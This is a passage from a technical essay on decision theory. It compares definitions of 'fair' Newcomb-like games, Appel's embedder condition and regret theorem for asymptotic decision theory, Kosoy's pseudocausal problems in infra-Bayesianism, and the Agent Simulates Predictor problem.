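The two tests also fail to distinguish the disputed games discussed earlier. In Newcomb's problem, with the agent's action used as both forecast and choice, a causal agent gets $1,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. The causal agent would have got the million if it had been falsely told that the game simply pays more for taking one box. In drnickbone's game, the timeless agent gets $1,000,000 and others get $1,001,000. The timeless agent would have taken both boxes if it had been given a false description that left out the simulation. Under both tests, therefore, Newcomb's problem is unfair to the causal agent and drnickbone's game is unfair to the timeless agent.

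In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone asks whether there is an intelligible sense in which the paper's own games are unfair but Newcomb's problem is fair. drnickbone admits that Omega seems to reward irrationality in the new games, but causal theorists say the same of Newcomb's predictor. Under either form of agent-relative fairness, each game is unfair to whoever loses it, so neither form distinguishes the new games from Newcomb's problem.

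### Fair to every agent, or to some agent

The optimality claim needs a single class of fair games for all agents. Defining a game as fair when it is fair to every agent gives such a class, but almost no games qualify.

If action y has a higher payoff than action x in some game, the game is unfair under the rival test to the agent that always takes x, because the agent that always takes y earns more. Under the delusion test, the game is unfair to the contrary agent, which takes the worst action. If it received a description in which y was the worst action, it would take y and earn more. So under either test, any game in which two actions have different payoffs is unfair to some agent.

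The second argument has a small gap. If the game contains a copy of the contrary agent, there may be no consistent answer to what that agent does. We can avoid this problem with a simpler agent that takes x if it receives the true description of this game and y if it receives any other description. This agent regrets knowing the truth, and its choice requires no calculation.

If all actions pay the same, however, no agent can do better than another and no description can help. The games that are fair to every agent are therefore exactly those in which what anyone does makes no difference. One example is a game with two plain boxes in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing and puts the money in the box this player won't take, so every player gets nothing. The choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill is unfair to an agent that always takes the $1, so it isn't one of these games.

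We could instead count a game as fair if it is fair to at least one agent. If there are finitely many actions, one of them pays at least as much as all the others, and the agent that always takes this action passes both tests. The class then includes every action-determined game with finitely many actions. (The rival test needs this limit. If players can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, every player does worse than someone else. The delusion test doesn't need it, since an agent that ignores descriptions never regrets having a true one.)

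The results are easier to compare side by side:

{E : E is fair to every A} = the games in which all actions pay the same

{E : E is fair to some A} = all action-determined games with finitely many actions

With "every", all procedures are optimal, so the claim is empty. Using "some" instead gives the action-determined definition again, which admits the shiny-box game aimed at argmax and all of Fallenstein's evil problems.

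### Optimal on the games that are fair to oneself

Perhaps each procedure should have its own class of fair games after all. The claim for a procedure A would then be that A does at least as well as any other agent in every game that is fair to A.

Under the rival test, the claim that no agent does better than A in games fair to A is true by definition, because a game is "fair to A" when no agent does better than A in it. The claim holds for the left-taker, whose fair games are the ones with the best prize on the left.

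The delusion test doesn't make the claim true by definition for every agent. The plain choice is fair to the left-taker under this test, but the left-taker loses it, so the claim is false of the left-taker. If, for each action, some description would lead A to take it, the two tests agree and the claim is true of A. The claim is true of the contrary agent, for example. Apart from games that contain a copy of that agent, the only games fair to it are those in which all actions have the same payoff.

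In an earlier forum discussion of a different game, a commenter worried that defining a class of fair problems might just be an excuse for not solving certain problems. Agent-relative fairness makes this excuse available to every agent, and worse agents can use it more often.

That suggests comparing agents by how many games are fair to them. Half of all simple choices between two boxes must count as unfair to the left-taker, but very few must count as unfair to the careful agent. This matches our sense of which agent is better, but it doesn't identify a procedure that is at least as good as every other. The careful agent loses the game targeted at it, while an agent that always takes the right box wins that game. Neither agent's fair games include all of the other's.

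Calling the careful agent better overall requires giving some games more weight than others. One of drnickbone's commenters imagined an agent that always does the opposite of what a traditional rationalist would do. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem but does very badly when choosing between different amounts of cake. Everyone agrees that the cake matters more, presumably because people meet such choices more often. drnickbone also asked whether an Omega is more likely to present Newcomb's problem, where timeless agents succeed, or one of the new games, where they fail. The question is sensible for somebody designing an agent, but answering it would show which procedure does best on average in some world, whereas the optimality claim was supposed to hold in every fair game, however rare.

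### Counting only competent agents

The trouble in these examples comes from agents that nobody would recommend, so one might ignore such agents and call a game fair if it is fair to every competent agent.

This requires a definition of competence. The natural one is that an agent is competent if it does as well as any other in every fair game, but this is circular. Two definitions that depend on each other can still have a single solution, as simultaneous equations can, but these have far too many.

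Suppose we use the rival test and the fair games are exactly those in which the left action is at least as good as any other. The competent agents are then those that do best in all such games, and the left-taker is one of them. The other definition, that a game is fair exactly when it is fair to all the competent agents, also holds. If a game is fair to all of them, it is fair to the left-taker, so the left action must be best in it. Conversely, if the left action is best in a game, all the competent agents do best there by definition. The same argument works for any agent in place of the left-taker, so satisfying both definitions is not enough to identify the sensible agents.

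One could avoid the circle by defining competence separately. An agent could be called competent if it takes the best option whenever the description is just a list of options and their payoffs. This definition excludes the left-taker, the contrary agent and, if the list can be long, the short reader.

But the argument about "every agent" applies again. For any game that isn't just such a list and in which two actions lead to different payoffs, there is an agent that chooses perfectly from every list but takes the worse action in that game. This agent is competent under the definition, so the game is unfair. The only fair games left are the simple lists and the games in which no choice matters.

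A stronger definition would have to exclude that agent too. But causal and evidential agents, whose theories are in dispute, both pass the simple test, because they take $10 over nothing. If causal agents count as competent, Newcomb's problem is unfair to a competent agent and so isn't in F. To include it, we must decide that causal agents are incompetent, and the main reason for deciding this is that they earn less in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who had already shown by another argument that causal agents are incompetent would have little need for the optimality claim.

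### Forbidding simulations of a named procedure

One of drnickbone's commenters proposed judging fairness by how the game works rather than by who loses. Under this proposal, a game is unfair if Omega simulates a specific decision theory, but Omega may still simulate whoever is playing.

This rule is attractive. It excludes the shiny-box game whether Omega predicts argmax or X, so it is neutral between them. It also excludes drnickbone's games, but admits Newcomb's problem, the long sum, and Appel's version of the shiny-box game, in which Omega predicts the person choosing. Simple agents are no obstacle, because whether a game counts as fair doesn't depend on how anyone plays.

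The commenter immediately saw the main weakness, which is that Omega might be simulating timeless decision theory even if nothing inside Omega is labeled that way. It may be impossible to tell whether a given computation is such a simulation, although the commenter still thought that recognizing one might be easy in most games.

No general method can determine whether a program behaves like procedure T. Suppose we had a program, the checker, that could always do this. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does whatever T does. The new program behaves like T if P finishes, and otherwise never produces an action. By applying the checker to it, we could find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

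It isn't clear what an umpire should look for when deciding which games to reject as suspicious, even with unlimited computing power.

| What the rule forbids | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The exact code of T | Omega changes a comment in the code, or rewrites it in another language |
| Any program that acts like T in every game | Omega uses a program that differs from T only in some irrelevant game |
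| Any program that acts like T in this game | The rule excludes almost everything, including harmless games |

For example, a host might always put $10 in the right box, for no particular reason. The left-taker doesn't take that box, so the host's habit produces the same result as a simulation of the left-taker. With only two actions, any fixed choice matches what a great many procedures would choose.

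Fallenstein's evil problems show how complete the disguise can be. In the one for the basic agent, a player gets the best outcome by taking a different action from B, where B is a formula equivalent to the basic agent's own action. Solving the equation for B gives an answer that doesn't mention the agent at all:

B is action 2 if ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, and action 1 otherwise.

B is action 2 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent and yet proves that it is inconsistent. Assuming Peano arithmetic proves only true things, it doesn't prove this, so B is action 1 and action 2 has the higher payoff. The rule doesn't name a procedure or run a program, and a logician could have written it as a hard exercise without having heard of the basic agent. The basic agent still loses because it can't prove which action B is, and for this agent the evil problem is the same game as a difficult question in arithmetic.

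The ban also excludes some games that seem fair, such as games against opponents whose methods the player knows. A chess program's moves depend on its code, so a match against a particular program contains a named procedure, but nobody thinks this alone makes the match unfair. One could forbid only simulations of procedures that a player in the game might be running, but then a match would become unfair whenever the program played a copy of itself.

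Another suggestion was to limit what Omega can learn from the simulation. In the ten-box game, Omega knows the exact probability that an XDT agent takes each box. If Omega could only run the simulation many times and count the choices, chance would determine which box was taken least often whenever XDT chose evenly. A rival would then have about the same 10% chance of winning as XDT. drnickbone replied that Omega could run a billion simulations, treat any small difference as a tie, and put the prize in box 1 when there was a tie. XDT could take box 1 slightly more often than the rest without Omega noticing and raise its chances a little above 10%, but a rival that always takes box 1 would still win nearly every time.

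Appel's later work builds the permitted kind of prediction into the description of a game. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* represents a game with a predictor as a family of environments, one for each policy the predictor might expect. An agent that departs from the expected policy receives an infinite reward. The agent judges each policy by its worst environment, so the infinite rewards ensure that only correct predictions affect the result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor expects one-boxing in the first environment and the box is full, and it expects two-boxing in the second and the box is empty. A one-boxer would get $1,000,000 in the first and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst case is $1,000,000. A two-boxer's worst case is $1,000.

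This format is a neat way to write games in which Omega predicts whoever is playing, without naming a procedure. But it also allows ordinary environments, such as "The blank box holds $1,000 and the shiny box is empty", even if Omega put the money there because X wouldn't take it. The format therefore doesn't exclude games that single out X.

### Being persecuted and playing badly

The left-taker loses in the same way whether a host always fills the right box or Omega fills it after predicting the left-taker. If the prize is $1,000 in both games, the left box pays nothing and the right box pays $1,000, whoever is playing, and the left-taker takes the left box. Under a definition that depends only on what each action pays and which action the agent takes, the games are either both fair or both unfair. So neither the delusion test nor the rival test can distinguish them, and changing how the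 payoffs are compared won't help.

If the left-taker's procedure had chosen the right box, the left-taker would have won $1,000 in the host's game, but in Omega's game the prediction would have changed too, and the money would have been in the left box.

We can use this to separate the two kinds of loss. Write E(x, p) for what a player gets by taking action x when Omega has predicted that agent A will take p. Let a be the action that A actually takes, so A gets E(a, a). The following definitions are not Appel's, but they fit the examples:

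A plays badly if E(x, x) > E(a, a) for some action x.

A is persecuted if it doesn't play badly, but E(x, a) > E(a, a) for some action x.

In the formula for bad play, A's procedure chooses differently and the prediction changes with it, whereas in the formula for persecution, another agent takes x while Omega's prediction about A stays the same. If the game doesn't predict A, p has no effect and every loss is bad play. In Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts whoever is playing, so changing the player also changes the prediction, which means that only E(x, x) is possible and no one can be persecuted.

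| Agent and game | Agent gets | If its own procedure chose the other action | If a different agent took the other action | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-taker, plain choice | $0 | $10 | $10 | Plays badly |
| Left-taker, targeted game | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | Persecuted |
| Short reader, long sum | $0 | $10 | $10 | Plays badly |
| X, shiny-box game aimed at X | $10 | $0 | $1,000 | Persecuted |
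| Timeless agent, drnickbone's first game | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | Persecuted |
| Causal agent, Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Plays badly |

These verdicts match intuition in all the clear cases. Simple agents no longer have an excuse for their mistakes, and the left-taker has the protection it did not have under the delusion test. An agent can also lose partly through its own mistake and partly because of the game. If X took the blank box in the game aimed at it, it would get nothing. It could have had $10 by choosing the shiny box, so $10 of the shortfall would be its own fault and only the rest would be Omega's doing.

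The last two rows also answer drnickbone's question. The timeless agent couldn't have done better in drnickbone's game by deciding differently, but the causal agent could have done better in Newcomb's problem.

A causal theorist will reject this answer, because the causal view holds the prediction fixed when asking what a different choice would have achieved. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent faces an empty closed box and would have got nothing by taking it alone, so on this view it plays perfectly. The timeless agent in drnickbone's game faces a full box and leaves $1,000 behind for no reason, so on the same view it plays badly. Whether an agent is persecuted or just plays badly therefore depends on what one thinks would have happened if it had chosen differently, which is what the rival decision theories disagree about.

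Someone who accepts the comparison still has to find p in the description of the game. This is easy if Omega announces whom it has simulated. In the arithmetical version of the evil problem, the description contains only a formula about consistency, which happens to agree with the basic agent's choice. We can treat the formula as a prediction, in which case the agent is persecuted, or as a fixed fact about arithmetic, in which case the agent has failed to solve a hard problem.

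## Comparing an imagined action with the agent's own action

In the shiny-box game, the argmax agent's embedder assigns the shiny box a value of $505, but the agent gets only $10 whenever it takes that box. In October 2018, Appel based a condition on this kind of mismatch. The condition was prompted by chicken, the game that had refuted the conjecture about regret-free embedders.

### Chicken against a copy

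Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Appel's version, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving and 0 for a crash. The agent plays against an exact copy of itself. A driver can also let a random number generator decide, with a 90% chance of swerving.

The agent has two embedders. The copy embedder puts the chosen action into both drivers' slots. The delusion embedder puts it only into the agent's own slot and leaves the opponent to choose as agents of this kind do. (The name is contentious. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* remarks that one could equally call it the real embedder.)

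According to the copy embedder, always swerving earns 0.8 and always going straight earns 0. Randomising does slightly better, because a driver sometimes goes straight while the other swerves:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

If the agent predictably followed this advice, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time. The delusion embedder would then assign going straight a value of 0.9, and the agent would switch to it. But if the agent predictably used the delusion embedder, both drivers would go straight more often, until going straight and swerving both looked worth about 0.8. The copy embedder's 0.81 would then be more attractive. Appel found one stable mixture and was moderately sure, but had not proved, that it is the only one.

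| Embedder both drivers use | Share of turns | What they do | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 90% | Swerve 90% of the time | 0.81 |
| Delusion | 10% | Go straight and crash | 0 |
| All turns | 100% | | 0.729 |

The opponent swerves on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of turns, so the delusion embedder, like the other embedder, assigns going straight a value of 0.81. The agent earns only 0.729. The delusion embedder's average is accurate, but on the turns when the agent goes straight because of it, the opponent goes straight too.

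Asymptotic decision theory checks each embedder against reality with the agent itself in the slot. This check can't remove the delusion embedder, because both embedders then describe two copies of the agent driving at each other, which is what really happens.

### The condition

Let Pₜ(F) be the probability that the agent acts on embedder F on turn t, and let ADTₜ be the action of the whole agent, including its choice of embedder. In the notation used for the regret-free condition, Appel's new condition is roughly:

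Pₜ(F) × | Expₜ[Fₜ(amₜ(F))] − Expₜ[Fₜ(ADTₜ) | ADTₜ = amₜ(F)] | < δₜ

The first expectation is the payoff F returns when someone puts its recommended action into the slot. The second is the payoff F returns for the agent itself, given that it takes that action. The tolerance δₜ shrinks towards zero as play continues.

In the stable mixture, the delusion embedder predicts 0.81 for going straight, but going straight on its advice yields 0. The agent follows that advice 10% of the time, so the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, and the embedder fails if the tolerance is below 0.081. The copy embedder predicts 0.81 and following its advice yields 0.81, so it passes.

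Causal decision theory evaluates an action roughly by the first expectation, and evidential decision theory by the second. Appel credits Abram, a fellow researcher, with the criterion for when the two theories diverge. The title *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* refers to the case where they agree.

The second expectation is the better guide to what the agent will earn, but relying on it alone is risky because an expectation conditional on a very unlikely event can be nonsense. A rich trader in the inductor's market could exploit this by betting that the agent will do terribly if it acts on F. These bets count only if the agent acts on F. They push down the conditional price, so the agent avoids F and the trader gets its money back. The trader can repeat this every turn without losing money, and the agent never tries F.

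Multiplying by Pₜ(F) prevents this. If the agent almost never acts on F, even a badly wrong conditional estimate contributes almost nothing, so F passes the condition and the agent judges it by its promised payoff. The agent therefore tries an embedder if its promised payoff is high enough, and the condition begins to matter as the agent starts to act on it.

The weighting also means that the delusion embedder never disappears entirely. If the agent acts on it with a small probability p and on the copy embedder otherwise, the opponent swerves with probability 0.9(1 − p), so going straight looks worth that much and really earns nothing. The condition then requires:

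p × 0.9(1 − p) < δₜ

With a tolerance of 0.009, p can be about 1%. If p is lower, the delusion embedder passes and has a higher predicted payoff than its rival, so the agent acts on it more often, but if p is higher, the embedder fails. By this calculation, which is not in Appel's post, the agent earns about 0.80 per turn. Its earnings approach 0.81 as the tolerance shrinks.

Part of Appel's idea appeared earlier in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which argued that the check against reality tests the wrong thing, and that an embedder should match reality when the finally selected policy is in the slot. A commenter there proposed requiring three expected payoffs to be roughly equal: the embedder's payoff for the selected policy, its payoff for the agent itself, and the real payoff. The commenter thought this was necessary for a sensible embedder but wasn't sure it was sufficient. Appel's version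 adds the conditioning and the weights.

### The sublinear-regret theorem

Appel also makes the check against reality conditional. For each embedder the agent might choose, the model must now give the right payoff on the turns when the agent chooses it, with rare choices again counting for little. With both checks in place, Appel proves a theorem about an agent with a finite list of embedders. It makes four assumptions about some embedder E on the list, the "true environment":

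1. The agent's expected payoffs are accurate on average in the long run.
2. The inductor's estimates of what the argmax agent for E would earn in E are also accurate on average in the long run.
3. E passes the check against reality.
4. E passes the new condition, so its imagined and actual payoffs agree.

If Uᵢ is the payoff the agent really receives on turn i, the conclusion is:

lim sup (t → ∞) of (1/t) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ [Eᵢ(amᵢ(E)) − Uᵢ] ≤ 0

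This is the earlier dominance condition, applied to the payoffs the agent actually receives. The agent's regret, which is its total shortfall against the argmax agent for E, may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of turns.

The proof uses a series of near-equalities. The agent's expected real payoff is an average over the embedders it might choose, weighted by how likely it is to choose each. The check against reality lets one replace the real payoff in each case with the payoff the chosen embedder returns for the agent, and the new condition lets one replace that with the payoff the embedder promised. The agent chooses the highest promise among the embedders that pass, and E passes, so none of these promises is much lower than E's. The agent therefore expects at least about what E promises. Embedders that clearly fail have little effect on the average, because if one had much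 weight, a trader would profit by betting that the agent won't choose it.

The first assumption is fairly safe, since the agent sees its payoff after every turn. Appel also describes a small change to the inductor that would guarantee that the assumption holds. The second could fail in an environment that gives little feedback about the argmax agent. The fourth doesn't hold automatically. In chicken, it holds for the copy embedder but not for the delusion embedder, although both reproduce what happens when the agent plays its copy. Appel observes that the known examples all seem to have a suitable alternative in which the action influences the opponent. But these examples are a few toy games, and the theorem requires the pattern to hold generally.

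The theorem also does not compare the agent with every rival. A driver who always went straight would average 0.9 against an opponent that swerved 90% of the time, as long as the opponent kept choosing as if it faced its own copy. The theorem guarantees only 0.81, the best payoff in the copy embedder.

A learner can also have low regret and still earn less than it could have. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both actions always pay the same amount, but the learner earns most by taking the first action with certainty. Since switching actions on a given turn would never have paid more, every learner has zero regret, even one that always takes the second action. The comparison would miss this loss if the embedder took the box's contents from elsewhere, but would show it if the embedder used the action as both forecast and choice.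 How informative a regret theorem is therefore depends on the embedder that supplies the comparison.

Appel hoped to extend the theorem to a list that grows over time, so that the agent would eventually learn any sufficiently well-behaved environment. Four obstacles stand in the way:

- The proof adds up one bet for each embedder, and the logical inductor's guarantee covers only sums of bounded size.
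- A trader who bets against failing embedders may earn less and less as the list grows, and the inductor has to prevent only unlimited profits.
- The small errors that the checks allow also add up. If the agent gains one embedder per turn, the tolerance must shrink faster than 1/t, but a tolerance that shrinks too fast excludes the true environment as well.
- Nobody knows how quickly the true environment comes to pass the check against reality. Appel considers this the largest obstacle, and says the rate might even be uncomputably slow.

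A commenter on the post questions whether the extra machinery helps. The inductor already has an expected payoff for each action the agent might take, and one could use these expectations as an embedder, which would always pass both checks. According to the commenter, no other embedder that passes can give a higher expected payoff, so the agent may do no better than a simpler one that directly uses the inductor's expectations about its own actions.

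### The condition as a definition of fairness

Appel proposed the condition as a check on embedders. One can also try it as a definition of fairness relative to an agent, and the verdicts that follow are worked out here from the formula. Let a game E be fair to agent A if, for every action a, the following quantity shrinks to zero in the long run:

P(A takes a) × | Exp[E(a)] − Exp[E(A) | A takes a] |

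The definition concerns whether an action gives A the same payoff as it would if someone put it into the slot for A's action. It doesn't depend on other agents' payoffs or on what A would have done given a false description.

| Agent and game | Action | How often | Imagined payoff | Payoff when A takes it | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argmax agent, shiny-box game aimed at it | Shiny | 50.5% | $505 | $10 | About $250 |
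| | Blank | 49.5% | $505 | $0 | About $250 |
| Agent that always takes the shiny box, same game aimed at it | Shiny | 100% | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Left-taker, plain choice | Left | 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Contrary agent, plain choice | Left | 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Short reader, long sum | Left | 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The definition correctly excludes the shiny-box game for the argmax agent. The two weighted gaps add up to $499.95, which is the amount the agent loses per turn compared with always taking the blank box.

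This test does not excuse simple agents for losing ordinary games. The left-taker passes up $10, but it gets exactly what the left box would give any agent. The same is true of the contrary agent, which the delusion test excused, and of the short reader, which both earlier tests excused.

Suppose that Omega aims the shiny-box game at an agent that always takes the shiny box. The agent imagines getting $10 from the shiny box and does get $10, so there is no mismatch. The $1,000 is in the blank box, which the agent never takes, so that box gets zero weight and the game counts as fair. The weighting keeps nonsense estimates out of the agent's learning, but it also removes the evidence that Omega has singled the agent out.

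Removing the weight doesn't help, because the payoff from taking the blank box is undefined if the agent never takes it. One could make the agent try the blank box on 1% of turns. If Omega foresaw these trials and moved the money each time, the agent would imagine about $990 in the blank box and find nothing there. If Omega predicted only the usual choice, the agent would find $1,000 there, as it had imagined. So the trials reveal the targeting only when Omega can predict them.

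Even for the argmax agent, the mismatch depends on who calculates the expectations. Omega knows what the agent will do on each turn, so it values the shiny box at $10 on the turns when the agent takes it, and the mismatch disappears. The definition therefore has to use the expectations of something that can't predict the agent, such as the agent's own inductor. This means a game can become fair just because the agent gets better at predicting itself, even if the agent earns no more.

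Newcomb's problem shows the same dependence. Suppose the embedder takes the closed box's contents from elsewhere, and a player takes one box half the time in a way that only the predictor can foresee. Taking both boxes then looks worth $501,000 to this player but pays $1,000, so the game is unfair to it. For a causal agent, which predictably takes both boxes, doing so looks worth $1,000 and pays $1,000, so the game is fair and the agent's loss counts against it. If the embedder uses the action to set both the player's choice and the box's contents, the game is fair to both players.

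The condition solves the part of Appel's difficulty about simple agents, since ordinary games no longer count as unfair to them, but it does not solve the part about favouritism. Although the same formula applies to every agent, it protects agents that can't predict themselves and not predictable ones. The shiny-box game is therefore unfair when Omega aims it at argmax and fair when Omega aims it at a procedure that settles for the shiny box.

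### Pseudocausal problems

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, defines a class of acceptable problems without reference to any particular player. Her definition is part of infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021), which interviewed her, describes it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents that can't represent their environment exactly, or whose environment can simulate what they will do. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Where it doesn't, it keeps a set of possibilities without ranking them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set.

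In the version Kosoy presented at a 2025 conference on agent foundations, a problem assigns to each policy π a probability distribution P_π over everything that might happen, including what the agent sees and does. The problem is pseudocausal if:

∀π ∀π′: P_π(the agent's behaviour fits π′) = 1 ⇒ P_π = P_π′

If an agent follows π, and π′ would make the same choices in every course of events that has a positive probability, the two policies can differ only in situations the agent never meets. A pseudocausal problem must then treat them identically. In Kosoy's summary, the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero.

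Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000 if and only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The coin lands heads half the time, and the two policies then produce different actions, so they can be told apart. The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is also pseudocausal, because every player reaches the choice where the policies differ.

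Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor does not meet the condition. An agent that always takes both boxes never sees the second box full, so its actions are also consistent with a policy of leaving the $1,000 only when that box is full. But that policy earns $1,000,000, while always taking both boxes earns $1,000.

Adding a little noise makes the game pseudocausal. If the predictor fills the second box by mistake 1% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second one full will sometimes see it full and take both.

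### How the infra-Bayesian agent chooses

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through several of these games. It converts payoffs into losses, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The agent doesn't know which policy the predictor expects, so it considers each possibility and assumes the worst. If the agent's action contradicts the predictor's expectation, that course of events is a logical contradiction, and its probability disappears from the calculation. This replaces the infinite reward used in Appel's earlier work.

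In counterfactual mugging, losing $100 counts as a loss of 1, getting nothing counts as a loss of about 0.99, and winning $10,000 counts as a loss of 0.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | Heads contradicts; tails gives 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | Heads contradicts; tails gives 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

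The agent therefore pays, although both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

In another example, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay him. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 in two cases: the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't. An owner who pays gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, so her expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An owner who refuses has an expected cost of $10,000. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but causal and infra-Bayesian agents refuse.

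A critic objected that crossing out wrong predictions by hand only returns the answer the modeller put in. Kosoy replied that the method matters for agents that have to learn what game they are in. Classical learning agents fail to reach the best payoff in some repeated games of this type, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner can reach it if the game is pseudocausal. A 2021 result by Bell and colleagues, cited in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026), independently supports her claim about classical agents. It shows that agents which learn the value of each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, which may not include the best one. A policy is ratifiable, roughly, if it still looks best to an agent that expects to follow it.

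### What pseudocausality guarantees

By Kosoy's theorem, if a problem is pseudocausal and the agent plays it enough times, the infra-Bayesian choice agrees with the policy that has the lowest expected loss. Functional decision theory would choose the same policy if its account of each policy's consequences is correct. The theorem also covers a somewhat wider class, which Kosoy calls stable problems. In a stable problem, there is a best policy such that if an agent following another policy would always behave as the best policy recommends, the other policy does equally well.

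Transparent Newcomb shows why repetition and noise both matter. Suppose that everyone takes both boxes when the second is empty. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the rule above. With 1% noise and a single round, an agent that would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full has a worst-case loss of 0.99. This happens when the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes. The second box is then empty 99% of the time, and when it is empty, nothing the agent does contradicts her expectation. An agent that would take both boxes also has a worst-case loss of 0.99, so the two policies tie.

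Over 1,000 rounds, if the predictor misjudges in k rounds an agent that always leaves the $1,000, only 0.99ᵏ of the probability survives. The agent's average loss is then roughly (k/1,000) × 0.99ᵏ, which peaks at 0.037 when k is about 100. An agent that always takes both still has a worst-case loss of 0.99, because a predictor who expects it to take both is right. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore leaves the $1,000. Without noise, the wrong prediction never produces a contradiction, and the two policies remain tied however often the game repeats.

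Kosoy argues that a definition of fairness should include pseudocausality, because agents can't learn to succeed without it. An agent that observes something its model rules out should abandon the model, rather than keep following the policy it derived from that model for that observation. This is a good reason to exclude the noiseless game when judging agents that learn, but it won't persuade someone who wants a theory for agents that already know the rules, as the optimality claim assumes they do. Kosoy also accepts that the condition isn't quite right for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of her theory, whose agents would leave the $1,000 in a repeated version of transparent Newcomb. She thinks a weaker condition may be possible.

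In her 2025 presentation, she proposes another standard of success because she considers functional decision theory's counterfactuals ill-defined. An agent meets this standard if it wouldn't gain by committing itself in advance. A causal agent fails in Newcomb's problem because it would commit to taking one box if it could. An idealised version of the infra-Bayesian agent meets the standard in all pseudocausal games that offer such commitments.

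There is still little practical evidence. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperformed agents based on classical decision theories. Newcomb's problem has only one decision, which every player reaches, so this result doesn't test the boundary set by pseudocausality.

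As a definition of fairness, pseudocausality treats all players alike and does not excuse simple agents for losing. But it counts the shiny-box game as fair, even when Omega designs the game against a particular procedure X. Every player reaches the choice and faces the same payoffs, so the problem is pseudocausal and X's loss counts against X.

The same thing can happen to the infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the agent has the right distribution for each policy. Suppose Omega designs a one-round game against this agent, and the agent can't randomise. If the agent knew that the $1,000 was in the blank box, it would take that box, and Omega would have put the money elsewhere. The agent therefore can't know the true payoffs while it chooses, though a rival may know them and collect the $1,000.

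## Agents and predictors with different computing power

The infra-Bayesian agent loses Omega's one-round game because it can't know something that a rival can. An agent can also lose because it knows too much. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, which costs it almost a million dollars. The computer scientist Gary Drescher seems to have devised the game. The first post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is by Slepnev (cousin_it).

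### A predictor that the agent can predict

One version has two actions. Action 1 corresponds to taking only the closed box and action 2 to taking both. The predictor reads the agent's source code and assigns a probability p to action 1. The agent then receives:

Action 1: $1,000,000 × p

Action 2: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Suppose the agent knows the predictor's program and has time to run it.

1. The agent runs the program and finds out what p is.
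2. Since p is now just a number, action 2 pays $1,000 more than action 1.
3. The agent takes action 2, whatever p is.
4. The predictor doesn't have time to run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 to 3 as a short argument. It concludes that the agent will take action 2 and sets p close to 0.

The agent gets about $1,000. A one-line program that always takes action 1 gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can predict its choice. Christiano defended updateless agents against evil problems by pointing out that the rival has longer to think, but in this problem the agent that thinks longer gets less money.

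The game is not action-determined. Suppose the predictor sets p to 0.5 whenever it can't work out what an agent will do.

| Agent | Action | p | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes action 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes action 1 after a calculation too long for the predictor | 1 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Takes action 2 after a calculation too long for the predictor | 2 | 0.5 | $501,000 |
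| Works out p, then takes the better action | 2 | 0 | $1,000 |

The first two agents act alike, but one gets twice as much as the other. Comparing policies doesn't help, because the agents observe nothing before they act.

### The same trouble with proofs

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines two versions of the ordinary Newcomb problem in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs about each other. One can search without limit but uses only Peano arithmetic (PA). The other can search only for proofs up to a certain length but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true.

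In the first version, the predictor has PA and unlimited time. The agent's program always finishes, so PA can prove what the agent does by following the program step by step. The agent, using ZFC, can prove this about PA, so it has a short proof that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent finds no proof that any action gets it $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that one-boxing gets it $1,000,000. It therefore takes one box, which is full.

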